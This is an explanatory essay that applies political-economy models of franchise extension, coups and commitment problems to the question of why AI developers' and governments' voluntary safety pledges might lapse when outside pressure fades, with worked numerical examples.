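# Why voluntary AI safety commitments might lapse once outside pressure weakens

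## What AI developers and governments have promised, and why the promises may not last

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies or governments about how they will build or supervise artificial intelligence. No court or regulator can enforce such a promise as it stands. The commitments typically cover testing AI models (the trained systems behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT) for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft, and holding back a model whose safeguards are not ready. Political economists have studied a related problem in the history of states, asking why ruling groups that feared revolt sometimes shared power, for example by extending the vote, when they could have promised better treatment instead. Their answer is that people had good reason not to believe such a promise.

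On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding".

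In early December the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause does not restore Anthropic's earlier promise, which also covered training, and Anthropic chose to pause at its own discretion. Anthropic (2026) had already said on its policy page in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. A company with that freedom may use it well, but if it stops doing so, outsiders have no commitment to hold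 it to.

### Three kinds of promise

A promise is voluntary here if nobody can compel the company to keep it, even if the company made it reluctantly and under heavy pressure. In March 2026, for example, seven large technology companies promised at the White House to build or buy the power that their data centres need, so that households would not bear the cost. Nilsen's CNN article *Trump, tech companies sign voluntary pledge to protect consumers* described the event as another attempt to calm voters' worries about prices before the midterm elections. The administration has no official tools to enforce the pledge, according to E&E News' *What to know about Trump’s AI deal*.

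Company pledges are the most detailed safety promises. The companies that matter most here are developers, which train the most capable AI models. They usually make their pledges in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model reached a defined level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic was to put stricter safeguards in place. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous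 AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that event.

Some of these promises have since become law. In the post announcing the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) noted that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Whatever a statute requires of a framework is no longer voluntary. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in separate documents and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

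Governments also promise to examine new models, set up institutes to study them, or bring rules into force by a certain date. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that asked developers to let federal officials see new models early. It allowed 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Governments can put pressure on developers, but they also face it from voters and industry. The September accord came out of a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Earlier that day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit the technology's development.

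The remaining kind of commitment is an oversight body, meaning a board, trust, evaluator or public agency charged with checking a developer's conduct. Anthropic has an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust that helps choose the company's directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust authority to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This goes further than a promise of good conduct because somebody other than management now takes part in a decision, but how much further depends on who can take the authority back. The trust's powers over reviewers appear in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic issued eight versions of that policy between September 2023 and May 2026.

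### The question

If a developer or government makes a promise because outsiders have the power to hurt it, what keeps it to that promise once they lose that power?

"Outsiders" means anyone without a direct say in a decision, including voters, customers, most employees, legislators dealing with a company, and foreign governments. Their leverage is their ability to penalize the decision-makers or withhold something they need. It can shrink for ordinary reasons, such as an election passing, a scandal leaving the news, a bill dying in committee, or a company finding other suppliers and sources of money.

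Not every promise starts with a threat. By Anthropic's own account, it wrote its 2023 policy to force itself to treat safeguards as requirements for launching models, and to encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. If that account is complete, fading pressure cannot fully explain why the company rewrote the pledge in 2026. The company gave other reasons for the rewrite: its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could easily meet the strictest requirements alone. One executive told *TIME*, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if rivals were "blazing ahead".

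If developers weaken their promises because of competition, they should do so when a rival pulls ahead, however worried the public may be. If they do so because outsiders have lost leverage over them, even a developer with a comfortable lead should weaken its promises as the danger of regulation or public anger recedes. Real cases will often involve both. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has long pressed for strong action on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The four companies could have retreated because they were racing one another or because the politics around them had changed, and the fact that all four did so is not enough to tell which.

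The accord fits the supposition better than the 2023 policy does. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. But the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to, so it is hard to say how much the pressure of September added.

### What makes a promise credible

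Game theory is the study of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. The parties, called players, can be people, companies or governments. The theory assumes only that each player has aims and pursues them with some consistency, so players need not be selfish. A developer that fears a catastrophe as much as its critics do is still a player, and avoiding that catastrophe is one of its aims.

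An example with invented figures shows how a sincere promise can fail. Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that looks dangerous in testing, and each delay loses it 10 units, net of any benefit to the developer. If it breaks the promise while outsiders are strong, they can make it lose 30 units, say through a new law or a boycott, but if they are weak it loses nothing. The developer therefore delays a dangerous model when outsiders are strong and releases it when they are weak, because in each case it loses less that way.

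The outsiders can make the same calculation in advance, so a promise made under pressure but meant to last after the pressure eases will not persuade them. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the promiser will later have both the power and a reason to break the promise. The problem arises even if the developer fully intends to keep its word when it makes the promise. A credible promise is one that the promiser will still find worth keeping when the time comes to act.

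An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own plan. In games that unfold over time, theorists usually also require each plan to remain the player's best choice at every later stage. The developer's plan to delay every year fails this test, because the developer would do better to release in a year when outsiders are weak. A threat can fail the same test. If customers would lose more than they gained from a boycott, the developer can ignore their threat to start one.

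Promises can nonetheless hold without any court when the players deal with each other again and again. What matters then is discounting, the habit of valuing later gains and losses less than present ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, 100 next year is worth 90 today. Let δ stand for the discount factor. Suppose that outsiders give the developer a benefit *b* every year, in the form of custom, permits or a light regulatory touch, and that they withdraw it for good after the first broken promise. Keeping the promise costs *c* a year. A developer that always keeps its word receives *b* − *c* every year, a stream worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) today. A developer that breaks its word now receives *b* once and nothing after that. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

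(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to δ*b* ≥ *c*.

With *b* at 12, *c* at 10 and δ at 0.9, δ*b* is 10.8 and the developer keeps its promise. Now suppose that each year there is a chance *p* that the outsiders permanently lose their power to withhold the benefit, after which the developer receives it whatever it does. The condition becomes δ(1 − *p*)*b* ≥ *c*. If *p* is 0.1, the left side falls to 9.72 and the developer breaks the promise. It does so at once, while the outsiders are still as strong as before, because a reputation with them is now worth less. In this simple setting, a promise can lapse before the pressure behind it does, just because the developer expects the pressure to end.

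One remedy is lock-in, which means changing who decides, or who can enforce, so that a concession no longer depends on the goodwill of the party that made it. Homer's Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. Semafor reported that an Anthropic board member used the same image to describe what the company's new policy avoids: "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The earlier policy was a weak constraint by that standard, because the company could rewrite it.

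### Why models of voting reform are relevant

In its background paper for the 2024 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) argued that harmful political institutions often persist because of a commitment problem. Two of that year's laureates, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, had applied the idea to voting rights. During the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most Western societies gave the vote to people who had lacked it, which is puzzling if one expects poorer voters to choose higher taxes on the rich. In *Why Did The West Extend The Franchise*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued that the threat of revolution forced the ruling elite to extend the vote. Handing out money would not have been enough, because payments at the time did not ensure that they would continue, whereas extending the vote changed who would make future decisions.

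That situation resembles the one behind AI promises in the ways that matter, because a powerful group faces an outside threat and can respond with a promise or a share in its power. The September accord leaves the same choice open, since its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the voluntary steps into laws and regulations. Applying the argument to AI developers is still an inference by analogy. Acemoglu and Robinson were explaining the behaviour of states, and some of the differences between companies and states strengthen the argument while others weaken it.

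Courts can enforce a company's contracts and charter, whereas no higher authority can hold a ruling elite to its word. A developer should therefore find it easier to lock in its commitments than a nineteenth-century government did. People can also leave a company more easily than a country. Customers can change suppliers and engineers can resign, so some of the pressure on a developer need not be political.

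Other differences make the developer's promise harder to keep or to check. Rivals may gain from its restraint. Outsiders cannot check how carefully a company tested a model as easily as they can check a tax rate. Some safety promises may also be beyond what a single firm can do. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest standard of protection against theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer may therefore drop a safeguard because it found that it could not build it, whereas an elite usually stops paying transfers because it has changed its mind.

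The interests at stake also differ, because an AI disaster could ruin the developer along with everyone else, whereas in a dispute over redistribution the rich lose roughly what the poor gain. The developer therefore has its own reason to be careful, though perhaps a weaker one than the public has.

The vote is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to AI developers. A working man who gained the vote had a lasting say in choosing the people who set his taxes. No single reform gives the public a similar say in a developer's decisions. The closest candidates are a statute, a board seat, a trust that appoints directors, or an evaluator the company cannot dismiss, and each gives the voter's role to someone different.

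## The franchise-extension model: when an elite shares power instead of making promises

A ruling elite that fears a revolt would rather hand out money than give up its control over taxes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, whether money is enough depends on how often the poor can threaten a revolt. The elite can keep paying off people who are dangerous most of the time, but it has to share power with people who are only occasionally dangerous.

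### The players and the order of moves

The poor make up a share λ (lambda) of the population, more than half, and the rich elite make up the rest. Each poor person owns *h*ₚ of capital, which here covers land, skills and equipment, and each rich person owns a larger amount, *h*ᵣ. The average holding is *H* = λ*h*ₚ + (1 − λ)*h*ᵣ. At the start, the elite has all the formal power (the power assigned by rules), so it alone sets taxes.

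People can use their capital in the market, where each unit earns *A* per period, or at home, where it earns a smaller amount *B* that the government cannot tax. The government taxes market income at a rate *t* and divides the proceeds equally among everyone, so a unit of capital in the market earns (1 − *t*)*A* after tax. If that falls below *B*, people move their capital home, leaving nothing to tax. The highest tax rate that keeps capital in the market is therefore *t̂* = (*A* − *B*)/*A*.

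In the model, a revolution always succeeds if the poor attempt it. They take over the economy's capital, but only a fraction μ (mu) of it survives the fighting, and the rich are left with nothing. When the poor are organised, μ is well above zero, but in other periods a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one. The threat frequency, *q*, is the chance that the poor are organised in any given period, and it does not depend on what happened in the period before. The poor therefore sometimes have actual power, through force and organisation, but they have formal power only if the elite grants it.

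Each period follows the same order:

1. Everyone learns whether the threat is live.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it does not, it sets the tax rate.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and do not revolt, they set the tax rate, because they are the majority.
4. People choose where to use their capital and receive their incomes.

The elite sets its tax before the poor decide whether to revolt, so it cannot cheat them within that period. The poor have reason to doubt only what the elite will do in later periods.

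Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single player because, they argue, rebels can exclude anyone who stays home from the spoils. They mention but set aside the possibility that each person will hold back for fear that the others will. They also assume that each side's plan depends only on who currently holds power and whether there is a current threat of revolt. Neither side rewards or punishes the other for past conduct, so reputation has no role. An appendix drops this second assumption. Temporary payments can then prevent a revolt even when threats are somewhat less frequent, but if threats are rare enough, the elite still has to extend the vote.

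### What each outcome is worth to the poor

With δ again as the discount factor, a steady income of *y* per period has a present value of *y*/(1 − δ). Multiplying any present value by (1 − δ) therefore gives the equivalent steady income per period, which is the easiest form in which to compare the outcomes.

After a revolution, the surviving economy produces μ*AH* per period and the poor share it among themselves. Each of them receives

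*R* = μ*AH*/λ.

In a democracy the poor choose the highest workable tax rate in every period. Each keeps (1 − *t̂*) of their own income and receives an equal share of the tax on everyone's. Since (1 − *t̂*)*A* equals *B*, this comes to

*D* = *Bh*ₚ + (*A* − *B*)*H*.

The elite can also keep control of taxes and pay the poor off while the threat lasts. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine, 2024) cites the Saudi government, which answered the Arab Spring protests in 2011 with a large spending programme. In the model, the most generous such concession is to tax at the full rate *t̂* whenever there is a threat. When the threat passes, the elite cuts the tax to zero, because nobody can make it pay. A poor person therefore receives *D* in a threatening period and only *Ah*ₚ in a quiet one. The difference, *G* = (*A* − *B*)(*H* − *h*ₚ), is the net gain from one period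 of transfers.

To value this stream, let *V*ₜ be its worth counted from a threatening period and *V*ₙ its worth counted from a period with no threat:

*V*ₜ = *D* + δ[*qV*ₜ + (1 − *q*)*V*ₙ]

*V*ₙ = *Ah*ₚ + δ[*qV*ₜ + (1 − *q*)*V*ₙ]

The bracketed part, which covers the future, is the same in both lines, so *V*ₜ and *V*ₙ differ by exactly *G*. Writing *V*ₜ − *G* for *V*ₙ in the first line and rearranging gives the steady income equivalent to the best unlocked concession, *C*:

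*C* = (1 − δ)*V*ₜ = *D* − δ(1 − *q*)*G*.

The concession is worth as much as democracy, less the transfers that the poor expect to miss in quiet periods. It prevents a revolt if *C* is at least as large as *R*. The two are equal at the threshold

*q*\* = 1 − (*D* − *R*)/(δ*G*).

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor prefer democracy to revolt, and that transfers in only one period would not satisfy them. Together these assumptions place *q*\* between 0 and 1. When *q* is above *q*\*, the elite keeps power by paying just enough during each threat to prevent a revolt, which costs it less than democracy would. Below *q*\*, even the largest payment would not prevent a revolt, so the elite has to extend the vote.

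### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. *A* is 1 and *B* is 0.6, so the highest workable tax rate is 40%. The poor are 80% of the population and own 1 unit of capital each, while the rich own 11 each, so the average is 3. The discount factor is 0.9, and 40% of the economy would survive a revolt.

| Outcome | Calculation | Worth to each poor person, per period |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers and no revolt | 1 × 1 | 1 |
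| Revolt | 0.4 × 1 × 3 ÷ 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Democracy | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 | 1.8 |
| Best unlocked concession | 1.8 − 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 0.8 | 1.08 + 0.72*q* |

The threshold *q*\* is 1 − 0.3/0.72, or about 0.58.

Suppose first that *q* is 0.3. The best unlocked concession is worth about 1.30 to the poor, less than the 1.5 they could get by revolting, so they would reject it. With the vote they get 1.8 and have no reason to revolt. Democracy cuts each rich person's income from 11 to 7.8, but a revolution would have taken all of it.

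If *q* is 0.75, the best unlocked concession is worth 1.62, and the elite need not offer that much. A tax of about 32% during threats, and none between them, gives the poor the equivalent of exactly 1.5. Counted from a threatening period, each rich person then has the equivalent of 9 per period, compared with 7.8 under democracy.

When *q* was 0.3, an enforceable promise would have worked as well for the elite as extending the vote. If an outside authority could hold the elite to a constant tax of 25%, the poor would receive 1.5 per period and each rich person would keep 9. Extending the vote costs each rich person another 1.2 per period, only because nobody can enforce the promise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reached the same conclusion with a simpler, one-period version of the model, in which an elite that could make binding agreements would never democratise.

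Greater inequality raises the threshold. If each rich person owns 16 units instead of 11, the average holding rises to 4 and *q*\* rises to about 0.81. An elite facing a threat frequency of 0.75 could then no longer prevent revolt with temporary payments alone. Transfers grow with inequality, but the gain from revolt grows faster because rebels can seize more from the rich.

### Why a frequent threat makes the vote less likely

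In the model, well-organised poor people can win fewer political rights than badly organised ones, because an elite that expects another threat soon will go on paying, and the poor know it. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, with its strong socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. In the example, once a threat arises, the poor who can threaten often end up with 1.5 per period, while those who can threaten only occasionally get the vote and 1.8.

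The *q* in the formula for the concession refers only to later periods, since the poor already threaten revolt in the present one. What they will accept today therefore depends on how strong they expect to be in future. Suppose that in the society where *q* is 0.75 and a 32% tax during threats prevents revolt, the poor learn during a threat that it will be their last. Without the vote, they can now get at most one period of transfers, and the whole arrangement is worth 1.08 to them. Revolt is still worth 1.5, so they will insist on the vote, even if the elite has paid what it owed during every earlier threat.

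The analogy suggests that outsiders who expect their leverage over an AI developer to shrink should demand arrangements that are hard to reverse while they are still strong, even if the developer has a good record. Whether they succeed depends on how much they can harm the developer. In the model, the rich lose everything in a revolution, so they will accept any terms to avoid one. Few threats against a company are that severe, and a developer may prefer a fine or a boycott to giving up control over its decisions.

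Angeles (2008), in *Democratization as a cost-saving device*, doubted that the poor look so far ahead, because they would have to recognise that their power is temporary just when it is greatest. He also rejected the assumption that their power rises and falls at random. European workers became steadily better organised, and the average vote for left-wing parties rose from 4.7% in the early 1880s to 33% in the 1940s. He thought elites gave way because the workers' parties and unions were permanent. He found it disturbing that in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory a permanently powerful majority would never get democracy.

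Angeles proposed another reason for extending the vote. People who march and strike lose wages, among other things, each time they renew a threat, while elections settle the same dispute with smaller losses. In his model the strength of the poor never varies, and the elite makes concessions only while the poor keep up the threat. If the poor would lose less from a revolution than from all those future threats together, no transfer will satisfy them and the elite has to democratise, so even a permanently strong majority can win the vote. With a discount factor of 0.9, this happens whenever the loss from a revolution is less than nine times the loss from one period's threat.

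Campaigners also need money and public attention to keep up pressure on companies. That gives outsiders a reason to prefer lock-in even if they expect to stay strong, a reason Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out.

### What the vote has to be like

In the model, the vote solves the commitment problem because of two assumptions. The first is that the elite cannot take the vote back. If they could cancel it as soon as the threat faded, it would be worth no more than temporary transfers (about 1.30 when *q* is 0.3), and the poor would revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that once people have the vote and have formed parties, excluding them again is costly.

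The second assumption is that the new voters can outvote the rich. In the example, the rich are 20% of the population. If the elite gives the vote to one poor person in eight, the new voters make up 10% of the population and the rich still outvote them two to one. The tax goes back to zero in the next quiet period, as it would have without the reform. Acemoglu and Robinson write in a footnote that a reform that leaves the poor in the minority "has no commitment value". If half of the poor get the vote, they outnumber the rich two to one and set the tax at 40%, the same result as if everyone had the vote.

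Real reforms often came in stages. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and Acemoglu and Robinson note that a model with more groups, such as a middle class, could allow for several steps. *Democratization or Repression*, a separate paper by Acemoglu and Robinson, gives another reason why an elite might avoid half-measures. The poor may take a small concession as a sign of weakness and demand more, which can leave the elite to choose between repression and full democracy. This argument depends on the poor judging the elite's strength from its concessions, whereas the argument about outvoting would apply even if everyone knew how strong the elite was.

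### Waiting for the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected Proposition 1, the formal statement of their main result, in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. In the original version, whenever *q* is below *q*\*, the elite extends the vote at the first threat, and the poor would revolt if it did not. But people who expect to get the vote soon anyway may do better to wait than to revolt. As Paine explains for a related model, an opposition that expects a better deal later may accept temporary concessions.

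The example shows the difficulty, although the figures below are new calculations and come from neither paper. Let *q* be 0.3, and suppose the elite departs from its plan and offers a 40% tax this period instead of the vote. If the poor are certain they will get the vote at the next threat, accepting the money now is worth 1.66 per period to them, more than the 1.5 from revolt, so they accept. The elite also gains, because delaying democracy leaves each rich person with the equivalent of about 8.3 per period instead of 7.8. But the elite will have the same reason to delay at every later threat. If the vote never comes, the transfers are worth only 1.30, and the poor should have revolted at the start. Neither side has a fixed plan that it would still want to follow once the other side had figured it out.

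The game still has an equilibrium, but in mixed strategies, meaning that each side chooses at random with set probabilities. When *q* is 0.3, the elite extends the vote about 25% of the time at each threat and otherwise offers the highest workable transfers. The poor accept the transfers about 93% of the time and otherwise revolt. Roughly one such society in six eventually ends in revolution, although both sides would have done better if the elite had extended the vote.

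Waiting makes sense only if the next threat is likely to come fairly soon. In the example, if *q* is below about 0.12, the poor reject any transfer and the elite extends the vote at once, as Acemoglu and Robinson originally found. Their result also holds above 0.58, including at 0.75. The correction matters for the wide range in between. It also doesn't change the result when the poor know they are facing their last chance, since they have no later offer to wait for.

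By analogy, legislators who accept an AI developer's pledge in place of a law do not necessarily believe that the pledge will last. They may expect to pass a law at the next opportunity and see the pledge as useful until then. This is risky, because the developer also gains from delay and the next opportunity may not come for a long time.

### Reform by degrees

The elite in the 2000 model must give the poor either full control or none, which causes much of the trouble. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020), a comment on the correction, treats democratisation as a matter of degree, so the elite can decide how much representation to grant.

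In the example, suppose the elite can permanently give the poor a chance *x* of setting the tax in any quiet period. The poor receive the highest workable transfers during threats anyway. The arrangement is worth 1.8 − 0.72(1 − *q*)(1 − *x*) to the poor, and the elite will choose the smallest *x* that raises this to 1.5, the value of revolt. When *q* is 0.3, *x* must be about 0.40. If threats are rarer, with *q* at 0.1, it must be about 0.54. When *q* is 0.75, no reform is needed.

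When the elite can choose the size of the reform, the poor gain nothing by waiting. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a later offer of the vote would have given them 1.8, which was worth holding out for. Now the elite never offers more than the equivalent of 1.5, at this threat or any later one. Without a reward for waiting, the mixed strategies disappear and the threshold returns to 0.58. Paine likewise finds that the gap caused by waiting closes when reform can come in any amount, provided the reform does not also make the opposition better at fighting.

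| Version of the model | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | Vote at the first threat | Temporary transfers |
| All-or-nothing reform, allowing for waiting | Vote with a probability of about 0.25 at each threat, otherwise transfers and some risk of revolt | Temporary transfers |
| Reform by degrees | Poor set the tax in about 40% of quiet periods | Temporary transfers |

A milder form of the paradox still holds. An earlier study by Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, showed that the more often an excluded majority can threaten the elite, the less representation it receives. They regard this as the model's key prediction.

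Partial reform is worthless as a commitment if the same people still win every vote, but a minority can be decisive when the majority is divided. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created elected district assemblies, known as zemstva, in much of European Russia. They could levy taxes and pay for schools and healthcare. The law fixed the number of peasant seats in each district, usually at less than half of the total. Yet research by Steven Nafziger, who also worked on the 2017 study, found that assemblies with more peasant members spent more on public services and taxed the nobility more heavily. Dower and colleagues think peasants in those assemblies probably found it easier to form a majority with progressive nobles.

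A company board works in a similar way. One public representative among nine directors can't change the outcome when the other eight vote together, but casts the deciding vote when they split four to four. How well such a seat protects a safety commitment depends on how often the other directors disagree about safety without outside pressure.

Sharing power can also make outsiders more dangerous to the elite, a risk the calculations above leave out. Paine gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 peace agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties. The defence minister then used his troops to attack the government, and by 1982 he had won. A ruler who foresees this may choose to fight now, from a stronger position, even if the opposition would have accepted a share of power. The opposition then has its own commitment problem,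 because it cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. Similarly, an AI developer may hesitate to give outside evaluators full access to its records, because what they learn could later help a regulator or a court act against it.

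## What makes a concession last, and what undoes it

In the franchise-extension model, the vote solves the commitment problem because the elite can never take it back. Real elites sometimes do take it back. Argentina gave all men the vote in 1912, but coups ended its democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976. People offered a reform that can be undone have to ask what will protect it once they are weak again.

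### When an elite can take power back

In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001), the rich can overthrow a democracy as well as create one. A coup always succeeds if enough of the rich take part, but the turmoil destroys some of everyone's income while it lasts. People have less income to lose in a recession, so that is when the poor may revolt and the rich may attempt a coup.

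If the poor would lose enough in a revolution, the rich keep power by paying them off in each recession. Otherwise, the rich extend the vote in the first recession, and what happens next depends on how much they would lose by staging a coup. If they would lose a lot, democracy lasts and the poor set whatever tax they like. If they would lose a moderate amount, democracy lasts, but the poor have to cut the tax in every recession to prevent a coup. If they would lose little, the rich take power in the next recession even if the poor cut the tax to zero, and the country keeps switching between democracy and rule by the rich.

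When the rich have little to lose from a coup, they stage one because the poor now also have a commitment problem. The poor would gladly promise low taxes for good, but the rich know that the poor will want to raise taxes again once the recession ends. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted the same problem with paying an elite to give up power, since nobody has a reason to keep paying once the elite has done so. Inequality makes the problem worse because it leads poor voters to choose higher taxes. The rich therefore have most to gain from abolishing the vote in the societies where the poor benefit most from having it.

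The invented figures from the previous section illustrate why the rich might stage a coup. Democracy costs each rich person 3.2 units per period, or 32 units in present value if it lasts forever. Suppose that the poor have permanently lost the ability to revolt, and that a coup would cost each rich person 20 units. If the rich can stage a coup in any period, the poor have to hold the tax at 25% instead of 40% to prevent one. Democracy then survives, but the poor get 1.5 units per period instead of 1.8. If the rich have only one chance, they take it, because even with no tax this period they would face 28.8 units of later taxes, more than the coup would cost. Both sides would prefer a permanent tax slightly below 25% to a coup, but nobody can make the poor keep to it.

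A constitutional limit on taxes could solve this problem. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the restrictions that kept the United States government from using income taxes before 1913. A constitutional amendment ended those restrictions, however, and Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that such a limit helps only as far as people expect it to last.

Some reforms, such as redistributing land or expanding schooling, are harder to reverse than a tax. Land and education reforms after 1948 seem to have helped democracy survive in Costa Rica. But such reforms take time, and during the delay their opponents have a motive and an opportunity to stop them. Fear of land reform contributed to coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. In Chile, 43% of the land that Salvador Allende's government had expropriated went back to its former owners or escaped the reform in other ways. An AI law that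 takes effect two years after it passes would also give its opponents time to stop it, presumably by lobbying for repeal.

### How actual power can hollow out formal power

An elite can also leave a reform in place and still get its way. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models a contest for power that an elite and the citizens repeat every period. Members of the elite can buy influence, for example by bribing officials or capturing a political party. The citizens could do the same, but each would gain so little that none does. Their strength comes from their numbers, and it varies unpredictably with how well they organise. In a democracy they also have a fixed advantage. Whichever side is stronger chooses the economic rules for the current period and the political system for the next.

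Suppose the elite has ten members, each unit of money buys one unit of power, and democracy gives the citizens an advantage of 20 units of power. Each member of the elite then spends 2 more units of money, which together exactly cancels the citizens' advantage. In general, if the advantage is η (eta), the elite has *M* members and a unit of money buys φ (phi) units of power, each member spends an extra η/(φ*M*).

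The members keep spending on influence until another unit would cost more than it brings in. Neither the price of influence nor the benefit of winning depends on the political system, so they spend enough to have the same chance of winning as before. The citizens can now vote, but economic rules favour them no more often than they used to.

The exact cancellation depends on strong assumptions. If influence is harder to buy in a democracy, the elite recovers only part of the power it lost. But citizens can also end up worse off. When overthrowing a democracy takes more power than steering its economic policy, the elite may get its preferred economic rules more often than it would without democracy, because it spends heavily in the hope of ending democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this outcome "captured democracy". Their main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War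 freed and enfranchised the slaves, landowners kept a plantation economy going with poorly paid, uneducated labour until the middle of the twentieth century, partly through violence and policies that made it hard for workers to move.

The model also implies that a somewhat stronger reform can backfire. A larger advantage for the citizens makes democracy worse for the elite, which responds by spending more to escape it. If the advantage is large enough, however, the elite may give up, because winning would take more influence than is worth buying. Reformers can improve their chances if, when they change the formal rules, they also make influence harder to buy or reduce what the elite gains from winning.

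A few AI developers facing a large public resemble the model's elite, because each developer has much more at stake in a safety rule than any one citizen does. By analogy, a new regulator with modest powers might lead developers to spend more on lobbying but otherwise behave much as before. This suggests giving a regulator substantial powers from the start and limiting the industry's influence over the regulator's staff and budget.

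### When one side is growing stronger

A concession is also at risk if the balance of power shifts after the two sides agree to it, even if both expected the shift. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon argues that a state expecting to grow stronger cannot commit itself to today's terms, because it will later be able to demand better ones. Its declining rival may therefore attack now, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

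German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon did not think this fear alone caused the First World War, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism is at work in several models of conflict, including Acemoglu and Robinson's. Suppose that two parties divide one unit of income each period. Let *V* be the present value of all that income, *M* what the declining party can secure by fighting now, and *N* what the rising party will be able to secure by fighting next period. The rising party can offer everything today, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less than *N* tomorrow. The declining party therefore fights if

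*M* > 1 + δ(*V* − *N*).

With δ at 0.9, *V* is 10. Suppose that fighting destroys a fifth of the income and that each side has an even chance of winning today, so *M* is 4. If the rising party's chance of winning will be 90% next period, *N* is 7.2 and its best credible offer is worth 3.52. That is less than *M*, so the declining party does better to fight. If the chance will rise only to 70%, *N* is 5.6 and the rising party can offer up to 4.96, so the two can settle. In general, bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting, while a slower shift leaves them time to adjust the terms.

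Fearon noted that a rising state may benefit from limiting its new strength, because it may then avoid an attack. In the old European practice of "compensation," a state that won territory would sometimes let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon interpreted the practice in this way.

If AI developers are coming to depend less on outsiders, the outsiders are in the position of a declining state, except that they can settle on terms a court will enforce. It is in their interest to do so while they still have leverage. The developer may benefit too. Lawmakers who expect to lose control of a developer have a reason to impose harsh rules early, and the developer might avoid those rules by accepting milder limits that it can't later escape.

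### Rules that hold because people can see a breach

Some limits on rulers last without any higher authority to enforce them. Weingast (1997) argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits. He treated the defence of rights as a coordination problem, in which each citizen's best choice depends on what the others will do.

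Suppose a government breaks a rule and thereby takes 3 units from each of two groups, and a group loses 1 unit by resisting. If both groups resist, they stop the breach and lose only 1 unit each. If one resists alone, it fails and loses 4. Each group should resist if it expects the other to, and otherwise do nothing. The government will keep the rule if it expects them to act together. It can make joint resistance less likely by harming only one group, since the other then has nothing to gain from resisting.

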